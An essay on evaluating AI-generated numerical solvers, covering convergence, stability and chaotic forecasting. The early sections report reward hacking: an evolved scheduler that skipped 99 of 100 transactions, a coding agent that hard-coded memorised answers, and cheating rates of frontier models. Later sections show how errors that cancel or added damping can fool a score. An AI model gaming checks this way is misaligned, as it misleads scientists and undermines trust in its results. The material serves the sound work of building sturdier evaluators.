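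Their transaction-scheduling task is close to a real instance of the rare-bug example. A program must order 100 database transactions in each of three workloads so that they finish quickly. The evaluator checks for duplicate transactions but not for missing ones. With forty seeds, the best program from a system called AdaEvolve scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. It scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. OpenEvolve's best program, at 4,973, left out about 45 transactions in one workload. EvoX's best program scored lowest of the three, at 4,386, and was the only one that scheduled every transaction.

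Only two of AdaEvolve's forty seeds found the extreme shortcut. A researcher drawing from the forty at random would have a 5% chance of seeing it with one seed, 15% with three, and 76% with twenty. The shortcut distorts even the single-seed comparison, where AdaEvolve leads with an average score of 4,766. If the two seeds that found it each scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, below both rivals.

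Oved and colleagues kept these programs in their results so that others could compare them with earlier work, and they argue that exposing the flaw is a reason to run many seeds. That is true if someone then reads the winning program. A scientist could deliberately use the same effect to find mistakes in the evaluator, by running a broad search that uses little compute before the real one and inspecting the top few candidates.

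### Whether better-behaved agents would remove the problem

One objection is that evaluators might not have to be so good if agents stopped taking shortcuts on purpose. The newest measurements give this objection real support. In mid-2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described models that exploited bugs in scoring code even though they showed awareness that users did not want this. A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). But according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks.

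*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more of the Gray Swan results. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1% (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%). Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, while Grok 4.7 reached 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The improvement is large but uneven, so whether a scientist benefits depends on which model runs the search.

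The rates also depend heavily on the test. Gray Swan reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick study that its author calls very tentative, found averages of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different set of tasks. On one task with a planted loophole, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment measured agent behaviour. A physicist's prompt for a better heat solver would contain no such line, so 34% may be the more relevant figure.

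Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested increasingly strict warnings on 22 models in cybersecurity tasks. With the strictest warning, which listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

Even a rate of 0.8% would be high for a search. A run in these tests is not the same as a candidate, but the same calculation applies. If each candidate independently had a 0.8% chance of containing a winning shortcut, a search of 100 candidates would have a 55% chance of including at least one, and a search of 1,000 would almost certainly include one. To keep the risk below 5% over 10,000 candidates, the rate would have to be under about one in 200,000. An agent that rarely cheats is a great improvement for someone who uses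 every answer it gives, but less of one for a search, which keeps only the highest-scoring answer.

### Agents that change with the evaluator

Two experiments suggest that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its evaluator. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave two commercial coding agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5), a real task from an app that helps people memorise the Quran. The program had to use an imperfect speech-recognition transcript to identify which verses a person had recited, and split the transcript by verse. The score added up three kinds of error, so lower was better. Each agent had three runs of up to 30 experiments or an hour.

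Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078, but all three Codex programs contained memorised answers, with between 19 and 41 verse numbers written into the code, while the Claude programs contained none. The correct answers would have scored about 0.008, because the labels for two recordings were inconsistent. Two of the Codex programs scored lower than that, at 0.0061 and 0.0050, which means they were fitting mistakes in the labels.

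For six further runs, the researchers added a held-out test, told the agents about it, stopped showing the expected answers in failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. The memorising and the gap in scores both disappeared. Because four things changed at once, the experiment can't show which mattered. An agent that never sees the expected answers has less to memorise, whether or not it knows about a held-out test.

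The held-out results show that Codex, the agent that had memorised answers, also wrote the better general algorithm. Its average error in finding and splitting verses was 0.085, against 0.121 for Claude Code. It lost overall only because it failed to reject one recording that was not a recitation, and the whole data set has just four such recordings. The first score did not show this because it combined the effects of memorisation and the general algorithm in one number.

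*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a research agent took fewer shortcuts after another agent, rather than a person, had repeatedly rewritten the code that directs it. The rewriting agent kept a change only if the research agent then did better on data it had never seen. The researchers tested the original research agent and two of its descendants on kernel writing, which had played no part in the selection. Each agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs for neural networks and counted a case as reward hacking if the speed gain did not carry over as it should. The rate of reward hacking was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the earlier descendant and 32% for the later one. It was 39% for a comparable agent that engineers had developed over two years.

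With 38 cases per agent, those percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases. The drop from the first agent to the last is substantial, but the last agent had only three fewer cases than the human-built one. The language model stayed the same, so the change came from the code around it, though Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites were responsible. A reminder in the last agent's prompts that data hidden from the model will decide the score may have helped. Another safeguard, a penalty on unusually high scores, never changed which program the agent chose. Selection relied on hidden data throughout, so the improvement is little evidence that evaluators matter less.

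### What an honest agent can and cannot fix

Honest agents improve evaluators. In the Quran study, both agents independently flagged a wrong label, and the researchers corrected it. The last agent in Srikanth and colleagues' sequence repaired a scoring script that marked every test as failed whenever one crashed. But an agent can only report the faults it notices, and the optimizer's curse applies just as much to the faults it misses.

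The heat equation shows how an honest agent can go wrong. On its original grid, the simple solver's hump at t = 0.1 is 1.2% too low. Suppose the agent lowers the rod's conductivity in the program by 1.1%, finds that the error on the test profile almost vanishes, and openly documents the change as a calibration. Physicists routinely calibrate models, so nobody looking for cheating would object. On the profile sin(2πx), which the evaluator never used, the error also falls, from 18% to 14%, so the change would improve the score on a held-out test on the same grid. But the program now solves the equation for a slightly less conductive rod. If the physicist refines the grid and the time step, the original solver's error shrinks towards zero, while the calibrated solver's error settles at 1.1%.

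## Convergence: why one error figure does not measure a solver

The calibrated heat solver loses its advantage over the original on finer grids. The table gives each solver's relative error at t = 0.1, starting from the profile sin(πx). The time step is 0.4h² throughout, so it shrinks with the grid spacing h.

| Grid spacing h | Original solver | Calibrated solver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15% | 0.04% |
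| 0.05 | 0.29% | 0.81% |
| 0.025 | 0.07% | 1.02% |

At h = 0.1 the calibrated solver's error is about 30 times smaller than the other solver's, and at h = 0.025 it is about 14 times larger. All six figures are correct, but a solver's error depends on the resolution, and scientists run the same solver at many resolutions, so a single figure gives only one point on the curve of error against resolution.

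### Consistency and the Lax theorem

A solver converges if its computed solution approaches the exact one as h and Δt go to zero. Convergence is hard to prove directly, because the error made at each step affects every later step. Mathematicians usually check two easier properties instead.

A method has *consistency* if its discrete rule turns into the differential equation as the grid and time step shrink. To check this, they put the exact solution into the discrete rule and work out what is left over, which is the *truncation error*. For the original heat solver, its largest part is

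(Δt/2 − h²/12) ∂⁴u/∂x⁴

Both terms vanish as Δt and h go to zero, so the solver is consistent. The calibrated solver leaves an additional 1.1% of ∂²u/∂x², which refining the grid does not remove. It is therefore consistent with the equation for the less conductive rod, not with the physicist's equation.

The other property is stability, which means that small errors stay bounded as the computation proceeds. A consistent finite-difference method for a well-posed linear initial value problem converges if and only if it is stable, a result called the *Lax equivalence theorem*. A problem is *well-posed* if it has exactly one solution and that solution changes continuously with the starting data, as is true of the heat equation.

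Many of the equations that agents work on are nonlinear, including Burgers' equation and most equations of fluid flow, so the convergence guarantee for linear equations does not cover them. For flows with shocks, the Lax–Wendroff theorem gives a weaker result. It covers conservative schemes, in which whatever leaves one grid cell enters the next. If such a scheme converges, its limit satisfies the conservation law in integrated form, but the theorem does not guarantee that the scheme converges. For most nonlinear solvers, an evaluator has to test for convergence by experiment.

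### Order of accuracy

If the error behaves like C·h^p on fine grids, p is the *order of accuracy*. Roy (2003), in *Grid Convergence Error Analysis for Mixed-Order Numerical Schemes*, distinguishes the *formal order*, which is the lowest power of h in the truncation error, from the *observed order*, which comes from the computed solutions. Given errors e1 and e2 on grids with spacings h1 and h2, the observed order is

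p = log(e1/e2) / log(h1/h2)

The first two rows of the table give an order of 2.0 for the original solver, as theory predicts, and about −4 for the calibrated solver. A negative order means that the finer grid made the answer worse.

If two sound solvers have different orders of convergence, their ranking can depend on the grid. Suppose solver A has error 0.1h and solver B has error 10h². At h = 0.02, A is more accurate, with an error of 0.002 against 0.004. At h = 0.005, B is more accurate, with 0.00025 against 0.0005. The observed orders are 1 for A and 2 for B, so B's relative advantage will keep growing as the grid gets finer. To reach an error of one in a million, A needs 100,000 grid intervals and B about 3,200.

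A is still the right choice for a physicist who can accept an error of 0.002, since B would need a finer grid to match it. So a test at h = 0.02 is fair only if an error of 0.002 is the accuracy she needs.

*PDEAgent-Bench* also tests each solver at a single resolution. The agent chooses the mesh and returns its answer on a prescribed evaluation grid. The solver passes the accuracy check if its error is at most ten times that of a baseline solver. The paper justifies the tolerance by noting that coarsening a mesh by a factor of two multiplies the error of a method of order q by about 2^q. A second-order solver could therefore use a mesh about three times coarser than an equally good baseline's and still pass. That tolerance is reasonable for a pass mark, but a pass doesn't show whether the solver's error would fall on a finer mesh.

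### Errors that cancel

The calibrated solver appears accurate because one error offsets another at a particular grid spacing h. In the simplest version, an agent tunes a coefficient until the error is |0.1h − 0.002|. At h = 0.02 the error is zero, so an evaluator that uses only this grid gives the solver a perfect score. The error is 0.001 at h = 0.01 and 0.0015 at h = 0.005, and it rises towards 0.002 as the grid is refined further.

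Cancellation can also be a real improvement. The two terms in the heat solver's truncation error have opposite signs and cancel exactly on every grid if Δt = h²/6, which raises the order from 2 to 4. At h = 0.1, the error on sin(πx) falls from 1.15% to 0.002%, and the error on sin(2πx) falls from 18% to 0.1%, though the run takes 60 time steps instead of 25. An agent that found this time step would have found a better method. On the test profile alone at h = 0.1, its discovery would look much like the calibration because both nearly eliminate the error, but refining the grid immediately distinguishes them.

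Two grids are not always enough to show whether a solver converges. Roy simulated nitrogen flowing over a blunt cone at eight times the speed of sound, using a formally second-order method that drops to first order at the shock wave. The error then has one part proportional to the grid spacing h and another proportional to h². At some points on the surface the two parts have opposite signs and cancel near a particular spacing. For example, an error of 0.1h − 5h² is zero at h = 0.02, 0.0005 at h = 0.01, 0.00038 at h = 0.005 and 0.00022 at h = 0.0025. Someone who compared only the first two grids would see the error rise and reject a solver that does converge.

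### Estimating the error without an exact answer

These comparisons all use the exact solution, which scientists seldom have for the problems they care about. *Richardson extrapolation* estimates it from two runs of the same solver. If the error is C·h^p, a grid r times coarser has an error r^p times larger, so the difference between the two results reveals the size of the error. With f1 from the fine grid and f2 from the coarse one,

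exact value ≈ f1 + (f1 − f2)/(r^p − 1)

The original heat solver computes a hump height of 0.36841 with h = 0.1 and 0.37165 with h = 0.05. With r = 2 and p = 2, the formula gives 0.37272, and the exact height is 0.37271.

With a third grid, p can also be measured from the ratio of successive changes: p = log((f3 − f2)/(f2 − f1))/log r, where f3 comes from the coarsest grid. For the heat solver, this gives p = 2.02 without using the exact solution.

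Engineers often report such a study as a *grid convergence index*, which Patrick Roache proposed in 1994 in *Perspective*. The index turns the change between two grids into an error band:

GCI = F × |(f2 − f1)/f1| / (r^p − 1)

The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on NASA's website, recommends a safety factor F of 3 for two grids and 1.25 for three or more. In its worked example, the pressure recovery of a supersonic engine inlet is 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 on successively finer grids. The observed order is 1.79, below the theoretical 2. The extrapolated value is 0.97130, and the index on the finest grid is 0.103%. *On the quantification of discretization uncertainty* (2021) points out that the index's error band is centred on the fine-grid result, not on the extrapolated value.

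Dividing by r^p − 1 also closes a loophole the tutorial warns about, in which anyone can make the raw change between two grids look small by choosing grids of nearly the same spacing. An agent rewarded for small changes would have an incentive to do this, so the evaluator should choose the grids. *Perspective* adds that journal editors and reviewers can apply the formulas to finished results even if authors are reluctant, and an automatic evaluator can do the same.

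However, none of this would expose the calibrated solver. Its results on the three grids also give an observed order of 2.02 and an index of 0.085% on the finest grid, but its true error there is 1.02%. It converges, but to the wrong answer. The NPARC tutorial also distinguishes approaching a limiting number from approaching the true solution. An evaluator therefore needs some problems with known answers, such as manufactured solutions, so that it can measure the order from actual errors.

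### Why a small residual can hide a large error

Another check that needs no exact answer is to put the computed solution into the equations and measure how nearly it satisfies them. The amount left over, called the *residual*, is easy to compute, but it can be tiny even when the error is large.

The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1. The guess x = 2, y = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by 0.0001. The residual is about 0.00004 relative to the right-hand sides, but the relative error of the guess is 100%. The two equations are nearly the same, so a large step along the line x + y = 2 barely changes the residual.

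The relative error is at most the relative residual times the system's *condition number*. For this pair, the condition number is about 40,000. For the steady temperature of a rod with a heat source along it, solved on a grid with spacing h, it is about 40 at h = 0.1 and 4,000 at h = 0.01. The same relative residual therefore gives an error bound about 100 times larger on the finer grid.

A residual can also mislead if it measures how well a solution satisfies the discrete equations, because those equations only approximate the flow. Roy's solver reduced the residuals of its discrete equations by about fourteen orders of magnitude, to the limit of the computer's arithmetic, but the estimated error in surface pressure on the finest grid still reached 1.4% at one point.

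### How AutoNumerics and AutoPDE check their solvers

*AutoNumerics* (Du, Sun and Yang, 2026) relies on residuals where it has no exact answer. The system takes an equation described in words, proposes ten numerical schemes, and writes programs for the best five. It first runs each program on a coarse grid to fix coding errors, then on a fine one, where it treats failures as signs of instability and adjusts the time step. When both systems used the same language model, its geometric mean error on CodePDE's five equations was 9 × 10^(−9), against 5 × 10^(−3) for CodePDE.

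They also tested the system on 24 problems of their own. Nineteen had explicit exact solutions, and on 11 of those the relative error was around 10^(−6) or better. Two failed, with errors of 61% and 98%. For four problems the only evidence is the residual, which ranges from about 10^(−13) to 0.002.

Du and colleagues' residual formula covers only the equation, not the starting profile or the boundary conditions. For the heat equation, a program that returned zero temperature everywhere would have a residual of zero and an error of 100%. Nothing suggests that AutoNumerics produced such a program, but a long search that selected on this residual could easily find one. An evaluator can prevent this by checking the starting and boundary values and rejecting any program that fails.

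Each generated program also computes and returns its own residual, which the system checks for validity. This gives the program some control over its score and makes residuals hard to compare, because programs may approximate the derivatives differently. The smallest of the four residuals, 9 × 10^(−14), belongs to an implicit finite-difference solver for Burgers' equation. Such solvers normally have far larger truncation errors, so the figure most likely measures how well the program solved its own discrete equations, as in Roy's case. An evaluator could get a more meaningful figure by computing the residual itself, with a more accurate derivative formula than the program's.

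AutoNumerics could support a better test because it already runs every program at two resolutions, although it uses the coarse run only for debugging. Comparing the errors of the two runs would give an observed order of convergence on the 19 problems with exact solutions, and a run at a third resolution would give one on the other problems. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the generated code has no formal guarantee of convergence or stability. They could also publish the residual beside the true error for those 19 problems, including the two failures, to show how far the residual can be trusted.

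*AutoPDE* describes a system that measures error directly where it can. After writing a solver, the agent runs pilot solves that take little compute and compares the measured error and running time with the benchmark's targets. If the error is too high, it refines the mesh or uses higher-degree polynomials. If the solver is too slow, it simplifies the method or loosens the tolerances. On 107 of the harder problems, removing this stage cut the pass rate from 48.6% to 37.4%, although the share of programs that ran hardly changed.

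The pilot solves make solvers more accurate on the test. But the agent can submit as soon as one run meets both targets, and AutoPDE reports no observed order of convergence. On problems built around a known answer, the agent's prompt includes the exact solution, so the agent can tune against the same error the benchmark will measure. It could therefore stop at a run where the error is small only because separate errors happened to cancel, without detecting it.

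One extra run would often show whether a solver converges at the expected rate. In one case traced in the paper, the submitted solver had a relative error of 5.9 × 10^(−7), about a thousandth of the permitted error, and took 1.05 of the 3.48 seconds allowed. Its elements have a theoretical order of 3 on smooth solutions, so a run with half as many mesh intervals in each direction should have about eight times the error, and would take less time. A very different ratio between the two errors would be a reason to look at the code.

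### When the observed order misleads

An evaluator that required the theoretical order would reject many good solvers, for example when the solution contains a jump such as a shock. *AutoPDE* compares two methods for carrying a slotted disk once around a square. Refining the mesh from 96 to 256 cells per side reduced a first-order method's relative error only from 1.19 to 0.95, implying an observed order of 0.2, and took about 18 times as much computation. A formally fifth-order method went from 0.78 with 48 cells to 0.46 with 96, implying an observed order of about 0.8. Neither method comes near its formal order, because the solution jumps at the edge of the disk. The fifth-order method is still clearly better, since it reached an error of 0.78 in 1.4 seconds, while the first-order method took 34 seconds to reach 0.85. In such cases, comparing error against running time over several grids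 is more useful than measuring the order.

The formula can also break down. In Roy's flow, the observed order of the surface pressure ranged from large negative values to eight at different points, and was undefined where successive changes had opposite signs. The same code showed clean second-order convergence on a smooth flow through a nozzle. This suggests checking the order on a smooth problem and using problems with shocks to test other things.

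Grids may also be too coarse for C·h^p to describe the error. Phillips and Roy (2014) note that Richardson extrapolation is accurate only in the *asymptotic range*, where the grids are fine enough for this formula to hold. *Surface-access limitation in catalytic porous monoliths* (2026), a study of chemical reactors, found that the result changed more from the medium to the fine grid than from the coarse to the medium, so it treats the extrapolation only as a qualitative guide. Four or more grids allow a better check. *Grid-converged Solution and Analysis of the Unsteady Viscous Flow* (2017) plots three successive grid convergence indices against grid spacing on logarithmic axes and takes the order to be constant if they fall on a straight line.

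The evaluator's own arithmetic can also distort the measured order of convergence. Salas and Atkins show in *On Problems Associated with Grid Convergence of Functionals* that the order measured from a single summary quantity, such as the drag on a body, can be wrong. Computing the drag means adding up pressures over a surface, and the error in that sum mixes with the solver's error.

On very fine grids, rounding error dominates. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, and the heat solver's approximation to the second derivative divides by h². With h = 10^(−4), a rounding error of 10^(−16) becomes 10^(−8), about the size of h², so further refinement makes the approximation worse. Very accurate solvers reach the rounding limit even on coarse grids. AutoNumerics, for example, solved one Poisson problem with a relative error of 5 × 10^(−16). If refinement raised the error of such a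 solver from 3 × 10^(−16) to 5 × 10^(−16), the observed order would be −0.7, even though the solver is about as accurate as double precision allows. An evaluator should ignore the order once errors approach this level.

### The cost of refinement inside a search

Refinement studies don't always need finer grids, which weakens the usual objection that a search scoring thousands of candidates can't run each one several times. The objection would be strong if they did, because with the time step proportional to h², halving the grid spacing h multiplies the computation by 8 for a one-dimensional heat solver and by 32 for a three-dimensional one.

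A convergence study can instead keep the evaluator's normal grid as the finest and add two coarser ones, each half as fine as the last. The NPARC tutorial recommends making coarser grids by dropping every other grid line. The extra runs add 1/8 + 1/64 of the original computing time, or 14%, in one dimension and about 3% in three. The increase is larger for other solvers, such as 31% for a two-dimensional steady problem whose computing time is proportional to the number of grid points. The coarse grids may also fall outside the asymptotic range, so an unexpected order of convergence on them should prompt a closer look and not an automatic rejection. A search that already tests candidates in stages could run finer grids only for the few that reach the last stage.

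The solver's interface is a larger practical obstacle. An evaluator can't refine the grid if the program chooses its own, as PDEAgent-Bench allows, so the task has to require a solver that accepts the resolution as an input. According to Wan and colleagues, CFDLLMBench examines how generated programs converge on 24 problems as the mesh or time step is refined, but benchmarks in general still assess accuracy, convergence and efficiency largely separately.

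Once the refinement study is part of the score, agents can tune for that too. Suppose the agent lowers the conductivity by 1.1% at h = 0.1 and quarters that reduction each time h is halved. The correction now vanishes as the grid is refined, so the solver is consistent and converges. On sin(πx) its errors are about 0.04%, 0.01% and 0.003%, far smaller than the original solver's on every grid. On sin(2πx), the same correction removes only about a quarter of the error.

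## Stability and robustness: longer runs and other problems

A refinement study runs one solver on one problem for a fixed time. Scientists also run solvers for much longer than the evaluator did, and on problems it didn't include. Whether a solver still works depends on its *stability* in the longer runs and its *robustness* on the other problems.

A stable solver keeps small errors bounded. According to lecture notes from Portland State University, those errors may come from the starting profile, the ends of the rod or the computer's rounding. The heat solver has the stability that the Lax theorem requires as long as its time step stays within a limit.

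### The limit on the time step

The solver's rule can be written as

new u_j = u_j + r (u_(j+1) − 2u_j + u_(j−1)), with r = αΔt/h²

where α is the rod's thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly heat spreads and equals 1 in the units used so far. The rule only adds temperatures and multiplies them by constants. If two runs start slightly apart, the difference between them therefore obeys the same rule, and the error can be studied on its own.

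Suppose the error is a wave along the grid, e_j = cos(kjh), where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. The errors at the two neighbouring points add up to 2 cos(kh) e_j, so one step gives

new e_j = (1 − 2r + 2r cos kh) e_j = (1 − 4r sin²(kh/2)) e_j

The wave keeps its shape, and each step multiplies its height by the *amplification factor* G = 1 − 4r sin²(kh/2). G is never above 1, but it can fall below −1, and then the wave changes sign and grows at every step. Since sin² is at most 1, G stays between −1 and 1 for every wavelength exactly when

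r = αΔt/h² ≤ 1/2

Any error on the grid is a sum of such waves, so this condition covers every error. Mathematicians call the method von Neumann analysis. *Problem class on PDEs and the CFL condition* credits it to Crank and Nicolson in 1947, with a more rigorous treatment in 1950 by Charney and colleagues, including John von Neumann.

The convergence study's time step of 0.4h² stays within this limit on every grid.

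### An instability that a short test misses

Suppose an agent sets r to 0.51. The fastest-growing error has a wavelength of two grid spacings, so it zigzags from one point to the next. Its amplification factor is 1 − 4 × 0.51 = −1.04. A rounding error of 10^(−16) in this pattern grows to only about 5 × 10^(−15) after 100 steps, but after 1,000 steps it is about 10, ten times the height of the original hump.

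This unstable solver would pass a test that stops early, and it would rank above the original on speed. On the grid with h = 0.05, the original solver uses r = 0.4 and reaches t = 0.1 in 100 steps, with an error of 0.29%. The unstable solver uses r = 0.51 and needs about 78 steps, with an error of 0.42%. If the evaluator accepts any error below 1% and ranks by running time, the unstable solver ranks first because its running time is about 22% shorter.

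Coarse grids can hide the fault. The fixed ends of the rod rule out a perfect zigzag, so the true factor depends slightly on the grid. With r = 0.51, it is about −1.04 at h = 0.01 and −1.03 at h = 0.05, but −0.99 at h = 0.1, where the errors die away however long the run lasts. An evaluator that added coarser grids to its convergence study to save computing time would not detect the fault on the h = 0.1 grid.

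Longer runs help, but no fixed length exposes every instability. If each step multiplies the error by −1.04, a rounding error of 10^(−16) grows to a size of 1 in about 940 steps. With a factor of −1.001, this takes about 37,000 steps. The evaluator should therefore run the finalists for at least as long as the scientist intends to run them.

A faster test is to plant the error. If the evaluator adds a zigzag of height 0.001 to the starting profile at h = 0.01, the solver with r = 0.51 enlarges it to about 0.05 in 100 steps, while the solver with r = 0.4 removes it. It is difficult to know which pattern to plant, because the wave calculation assumes that the coefficients are the same everywhere. Where they vary, MIT's *von Neumann Stability Analysis* recommends applying the calculation to a version of the scheme with "frozen" coefficients, but warns that this can be tricky.

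### Stability bought with damping

An agent that has to keep its solver from blowing up can simply smooth the solution at every step. The effect is easiest to see in the transport equation, ∂u/∂t + c ∂u/∂x = 0, which moves a profile at speed c without changing its shape. According to Drexel University's *Von Neumann Stability Analysis for the FTCS diffusion scheme*, the obvious explicit scheme works for the heat equation with small enough time steps but is unstable for the transport equation with any time step.

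A classical remedy, the Lax–Friedrichs scheme, starts each update from the average of the two neighbouring values instead of the value at the point itself. This makes the scheme stable as long as the profile moves no more than one grid spacing per step. But averaging also flattens waves that would keep their full height in the exact solution. If the profile moves half a grid spacing per step, a wave with ten grid points per wavelength loses 14% of its height at each step. After travelling one wavelength, it has only 5% of its original height.

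The scheme converges. With 100 points per wavelength, the wave keeps 74% of its height over the same distance. A refinement study would therefore reveal the damping, but a test that only checks for infinite or very large values would pass the solver at every resolution.

An ordinary error score can reward damping. Suppose a solver preserves the wave's height but lets it lag behind the exact solution by a fraction s of a wavelength. Its relative error is 2 sin(πs), which reaches 100% when s is one sixth. A program that outputs zero everywhere also has an error of 100%, so once the lag exceeds a sixth of a wavelength, the agent can improve its score by erasing the wave. But a coastal engineer who wants to know how high the waves will be would much prefer the solver that lags. The evaluator can avoid rewarding damping by scoring the wave's height and position separately.

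A scheme can also be stable but inaccurate. The simplest implicit scheme for the heat equation solves for all the new values at once and is stable for any time step. But if it covers the whole run to t = 0.1 in a single step, the hump comes out 35% too high.

### Solvers that learn their own update

Some agents build solvers in which a neural network learns the update from data. Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, note that many such models become unstable or excessively diffusive in long runs, the same two faults as in the hand-written schemes. They separate the error ε that a solver adds at each step from the factor a by which it multiplies the error already present. If both stay constant, the error after k steps is approximately

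ε (a^k − 1)/(a − 1)

Training usually minimises only ε, which can rank solvers in the wrong order. Suppose solver A adds an error of 10^(−6) per step and has a = 1.05, while solver B adds 10^(−5) and has a = 1.0002.

| Steps | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 0.0026 | 0.0010 |
| 200 | 0.35 | 0.0020 |

A one-step test rates A ten times better than B. After 200 steps, A's error is about 170 times larger.

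These values of a are close to measured ones. Ainslie and colleagues trained 29 models on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard one-dimensional chaotic test problem. The two that predicted the next state directly amplified errors by about 5% or 6% per step, and their errors reached the maximum within a few hundred steps. The other 27 learned a rate of change and passed it to a classical integration method, so a stayed very close to 1. The researchers calculated a from the trained model's derivative before any long run, so an evaluator could use it as an early warning that needs little computing time.

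It would be a poor score, though, because a program that returns its input unchanged has a = 1, and a heavily damped one has a below 1. Ainslie and colleagues note that the integration method in their own models would keep a near 1 even if the network had learned the wrong equation. A value near 1 also doesn't guarantee an accurate long run. One of the models with such a value added enough error at each step to drift away from the true solution within 10,000 steps.

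For this equation, moreover, the right value of a is slightly above 1, because the exact solution itself amplifies small differences.

### Chaotic flows

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states move apart exponentially until they are unrelated. The *Lyapunov time* is the average time a small difference takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. It is about 1.2 time units for the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that Edward Lorenz derived from a model of convection. A rounding error of 10^(−16) therefore takes about 37 Lyapunov times to grow to a size of about 1. Making a solver a thousand times more accurate extends its useful forecast by only about seven Lyapunov times.

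After that, pointwise error stops measuring quality. Two correct solvers will produce states that differ by about 1.4 standard deviations, as much as two states drawn at random. A program that always outputs the long-term average is off by only 1 standard deviation, so it scores better than a correct solver.

*From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) argues that a learned solver will eventually diverge on any sufficiently hard problem, so the practical question is how long it needs to be accurate. An evaluator can score a chaotic forecast by its *valid time*, the time until the error first exceeds a set threshold, or by its error early in the forecast. *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) measures error at one and five Lyapunov times on 500 held-out trajectories, and uses separate measures for long-term behaviour.

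Those long-term measures compare statistics. *Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) explains that although individual trajectories are unpredictable, averages along a typical trajectory settle to fixed values. A climate model, for example, can get average rainfall right without predicting the weather on a given day. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) runs 5,000 states forward with both the true equations and the learned model, then measures the distance between the two resulting clouds of points. The distance eventually levels off because the model settles into its own long-run statistics, which may differ from the true ones.

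A search needs to score both short forecasts and long-run statistics. A program that ignored its starting state and replayed a stored trajectory of the true system would have perfect long-run statistics. Good short forecasts, in turn, do not guarantee good long runs. Nayanananda and Xie (2026), in *Rollout Scheduling for Chaotic Neural ODEs*, trained 65 models on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, and most of the training configurations gave useful forecasts for about two Lyapunov times. They then started three long runs from each model. None of the 195 runs reached 200 Lyapunov times without blowing up, and half had failed by 16.

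They found the opposite fault in ten models of Lorenz-63. All ten stayed bounded for the full 200 Lyapunov times but settled into the wrong long-run behaviour, so a check for blow-up would have passed them.

### How much of a score difference is noise

Replacing pointwise error with statistics brings a new source of error, because a run of finite length gives only an estimate of each average. Oliver, Malaya and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating Uncertainties in Statistics Computed from DNS*, worked out the size of this error for turbulence. (DNS, direct numerical simulation, computes a turbulent flow in full detail, without a simplified model of the small eddies.) Successive snapshots of a flow resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent samples. For N snapshots with standard deviation σ, the variance of the average is approximately

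σ² T₀ / N

where T₀ is the number of snapshots it takes to gain the equivalent of one independent sample. If T₀ is 100 and σ is 1, then 10,000 snapshots are worth 100 independent ones. The standard error is 0.1, ten times what someone would calculate by treating every snapshot as independent.

Suppose an evaluator compares the average flow speed from two candidates, each with a standard error of 0.1. The difference between them has a standard error of 0.14, so the difference must be about 0.28 before chance is an unlikely explanation. Starting both candidates from the same state doesn't help much, because in a chaotic flow their trajectories soon separate. Halving these standard errors requires runs four times as long. Because a search favours candidates that scored well by chance, the evaluator should rerun the top candidates from new starting states.

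Noise also interferes with refinement studies. Oliver and colleagues show that it can make the observed order of accuracy negative or leave the formula for that order without a solution. Their method estimates the sampling error and the discretisation error together, using what is already known about the scheme's order. When they applied it to channel flow, the discretisation error in quantities such as the average velocity was generally well below 1%, but it was often as large as the sampling error or larger. This contradicts the usual assumption that sampling error dominates. An evaluator for such a flow therefore has to allow for both errors.

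Reference values also contain errors. *Quantification of Model Uncertainty in RANS Simulations* (2018) notes that researchers have long treated direct simulations as the gold standard for judging turbulence models, although these simulations have their own sampling and discretisation errors. Once a candidate is closer to the reference than the reference is to the truth, further gains in the score don't show that the candidate is more accurate.

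### Robustness over a set of problems

A solver that is stable on one problem can be useless on another, so calling a solver "robust" means little without specifying the set of problems. For the physicist with the rod, the set might contain every starting profile with temperatures between 0 and 1 and no feature narrower than a tenth of the rod.

Evaluators then have to reduce many errors to a few numbers. The *mean* is the most common summary. The *worst case* is the largest error. A *quantile* is the value that a given share of the errors fall at or below. The *failure rate* is the share of problems on which the solver gives no answer or an unacceptable one. The table compares three solvers on the same ten problems and counts an error above 0.1 as a failure.

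| | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | nine of 0.01, one of 0.5 | ten of 0.08 | nine of 0.01, aborts on one |
| Mean of completed runs | 0.059 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 90% quantile of completed runs | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Worst completed run | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 0% | 10% |

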